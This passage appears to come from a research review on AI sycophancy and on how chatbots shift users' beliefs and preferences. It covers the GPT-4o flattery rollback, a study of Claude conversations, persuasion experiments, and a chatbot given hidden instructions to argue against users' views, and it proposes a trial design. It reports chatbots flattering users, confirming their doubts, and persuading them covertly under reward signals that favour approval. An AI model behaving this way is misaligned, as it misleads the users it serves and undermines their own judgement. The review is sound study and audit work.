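On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the flattery to a reward signal that the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' saved memories also made the problem worse in some cases.

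OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the favourable numbers. A developer should expect a model that learns to win approval to get high approval, whether it has become more helpful or only more agreeable. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

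This was a real deployment with real ratings, so it partly addresses the objection to the simulations. But it is still weak evidence about preference change, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what users believed or wanted before and after it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery pleases users at first but later disappoints them. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period can also reward converting someone like Bob. An auditor should ask whose preferences the long-term measure uses.

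### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, ones in which users let Claude make moral judgements for them, and ones in which users let it make their personal decisions or write their personal messages.

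Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. That would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

These figures measure risk, because a single conversation seldom shows what happened to the user. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. For example, some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found no sign of anyone adopting a moral judgement that wasn't their own, but people may not notice when they do, or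 may never mention it to the chatbot.

Users invited much of this by asking whether they were being followed or whether a partner was abusive, and the chatbot emphatically agreed. An assistant can do this without planning to change anyone. It only has to treat a request for confirmation as a reliable guide to what the person wants. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs alone.

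In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which a user had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which a user had acted against their values scored well below average, probably because the classifier found them only when users expressed regret. Designers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find harm that users recognise, but users who have adopted a false belief may rate the conversation well.

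Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick one. The picked replies were harmful about as often as replies chosen at random, so the preference model neither strongly rewarded taking over a user's judgement nor protected against it. The model that graded the replies for harm was inconsistent, so the real difference between picked and random replies could be somewhat larger or smaller.

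### How far a chatbot can move people

An incentive to persuade matters more if the chatbot is good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the conversations moved people by these amounts:

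| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were barely more likely to suspect a lie when more of the claims were false.

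The AI also changed what people did. Participants got a £1 bonus that they could donate to a children's charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than those who had had a neutral chat. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence.

Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. Some might have switched anyway, so the true success rate is probably lower. The dinner example assumed that a quick nudge works 80 per cent of the time. These conversations worked less often and typically took 14 minutes, which is a long time for a decision about dinner. Most of the effect also wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

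### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People in those experiments had agreed to discuss a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to daily use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans who had already used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

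| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The chatbot had few chances to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for who received an argument only doubled the effect, to 0.068, so a lack of openings doesn't explain the whole gap.

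Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but the hidden arguments could be weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day, the estimated effect was 0.099, although that comparison is not randomised.

Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instructions were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives users some protection, since a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to avoid such instructions.

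The result is less reassuring about Alice than about hidden political messages, because basic income seldom comes up, while a dietary assistant discusses food every day. The researchers also told their chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to succeed. An assistant trained for months on its users' later satisfaction would have more chances to persuade them, and its training would reward it for learning which arguments work. The 1-point estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1.6-point shift in the opposite direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one.

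### Manipulative wording and unintended influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counted manipulative phrases and followed people for weeks, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about policy, money or health. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had only the goal and a rule against deception. A comparison group read one-sided information cards without any AI.

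On policy questions, 30.3 per cent of replies from the first version contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent from the second. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. Counting manipulative phrases can show that a chatbot treats people badly, but it is a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds. Because both versions were instructed to take a side, the experiment measures the model's ability to persuade and doesn't show what it would do under its own training objective.

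A chatbot can also influence people without such orders. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Before one of the dilemmas, most participants talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a chatbot then put more weight on personal goals and less on obligations to others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared.

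Even a neutral discussion can therefore change what people care about while they are deciding. If Alice orders dinner straight after a chat, a brief shift is enough to change what she orders. However, everyone in the study saw some AI text, so the study doesn't show how participants would have answered without any.

Some changes in users last longer and affect how they relate to the assistant itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people through 28 days of conversations with AI. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a person rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent overall, and from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among people assigned to personal conversations. It hardly changed among those assigned to other subjects. A test of Alice's assistant that covered only food would miss this kind of change.

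### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies how much the assistant knows about what its user wants. Three searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that did so and then measured whether people's preferences changed. An older study or one published elsewhere may exist, but no one seems to have tested the effect of preference uncertainty directly on people.

Several studies come close to testing whether a chatbot tries to shape its users. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot began questioning human participants with either a more or a less informed belief. But the researchers assigned the participants their goals, so the participants had no preferences of their own for the robot to change. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes a prompt that requires an agent to state at every step whether it is unsure about a relevant preference and, if so, to ask before acting,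 but the users in that test were simulated.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to make everyday choices such as finding a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a requirement the participants had been given. They were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

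This complicates the advice to replace nudges with questions, because a fair question may leave Alice's tastes unchanged and still make her less likely to notice a bad recommendation. But the experiment tested how asking questions affected what people accepted. It did not vary the assistant's uncertainty or measure whether people's preferences changed.

### A trial that varies uncertainty

A developer could fill the gap with a trial of the dietary assistant. Every participant with an assistant first answers neutral questions about food, and chance decides whether the assistant sees the answers. The trial needs five groups:

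| Group | Does the assistant see the answers? | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain menu | There is no assistant | Nothing |
| Informed | Yes | Ask or persuade |
| Uninformed | No | Ask or persuade |
| Questions only | No | Ask |
| Persuasion only | No | Persuade |

Comparing the informed and uninformed groups isolates the effect of uncertainty. Comparing the last two groups shows how the effects of asking and nudging differ, and the plain menu shows how much people would have changed anyway. The developer should train all four assistants on the same objective and shouldn't tell any of them to change people's minds. If they were told to, the trial would measure how well they follow that instruction.

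The participants answer the same questions again at the end and a month later, because Rahman and colleagues saw effects fade, as did Hackenburg and colleagues. Answering questions can also shape a preference, so half of the plain-menu group should skip the first round. The developer should also record which preferences people consider settled. *Beyond expert users* (2026) did this for ten features of a sweater. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) warns that someone with no fixed preference may never give a stable answer, however often the assistant asks.

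The analysis should track each person as well as the group average. A useful measure is how often people come to want the option that the uninformed assistant wrongly guessed they wanted at the start. For the other groups, the developer can compute the guess this assistant would have made without showing it to anyone. Suppose the guess is wrong for 40 per cent of people. Among them, if 8 per cent of those given a plain menu come to want the guessed option anyway, and 15 per cent of those given the uninformed assistant do, then the assistant is leading some people to want what it wrongly guessed they wanted.

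To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 8 and 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group in the trial needs about 800 people, including about 320 whom the assistant misjudged. Detecting a rise from 8 to 9 per cent would take about 12,000 misjudged people in each group. A small trial could therefore miss an effect that would matter across millions of users.

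Vulnerable users need separate attention because a group's average can hide effects on them. If 2 per cent of an 800-person group, or 16 people, are easy to exploit, an assistant that changed half of them would move the average by only 1 percentage point. The developer could recruit more people who rely heavily on chatbots or say they are easily persuaded, and analyse their results separately. Tests with real people should use harmless choices, such as between two equally healthy meals. Simulated users are safer for tests involving drugs, self-harm or debt. Changing one line of a simulated user's description is an easy way to check whether the assistant treats vulnerable users differently.

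The pattern of results would help the developer choose a repair:

- If the uninformed assistant mostly asks questions and changes no more people than the informed one, uncertainty isn't adding to its influence.
- If it moves more people towards its early guesses, that points to the prediction motive, while a shift towards easier meals in both groups points to the satisfaction motive.
- If people change in no direction that benefits the assistant, the developer should try a limit on change.
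- If people in the questions-only group keep their preferences but overlook deliberately planted mistakes, the questions are making them too trusting.
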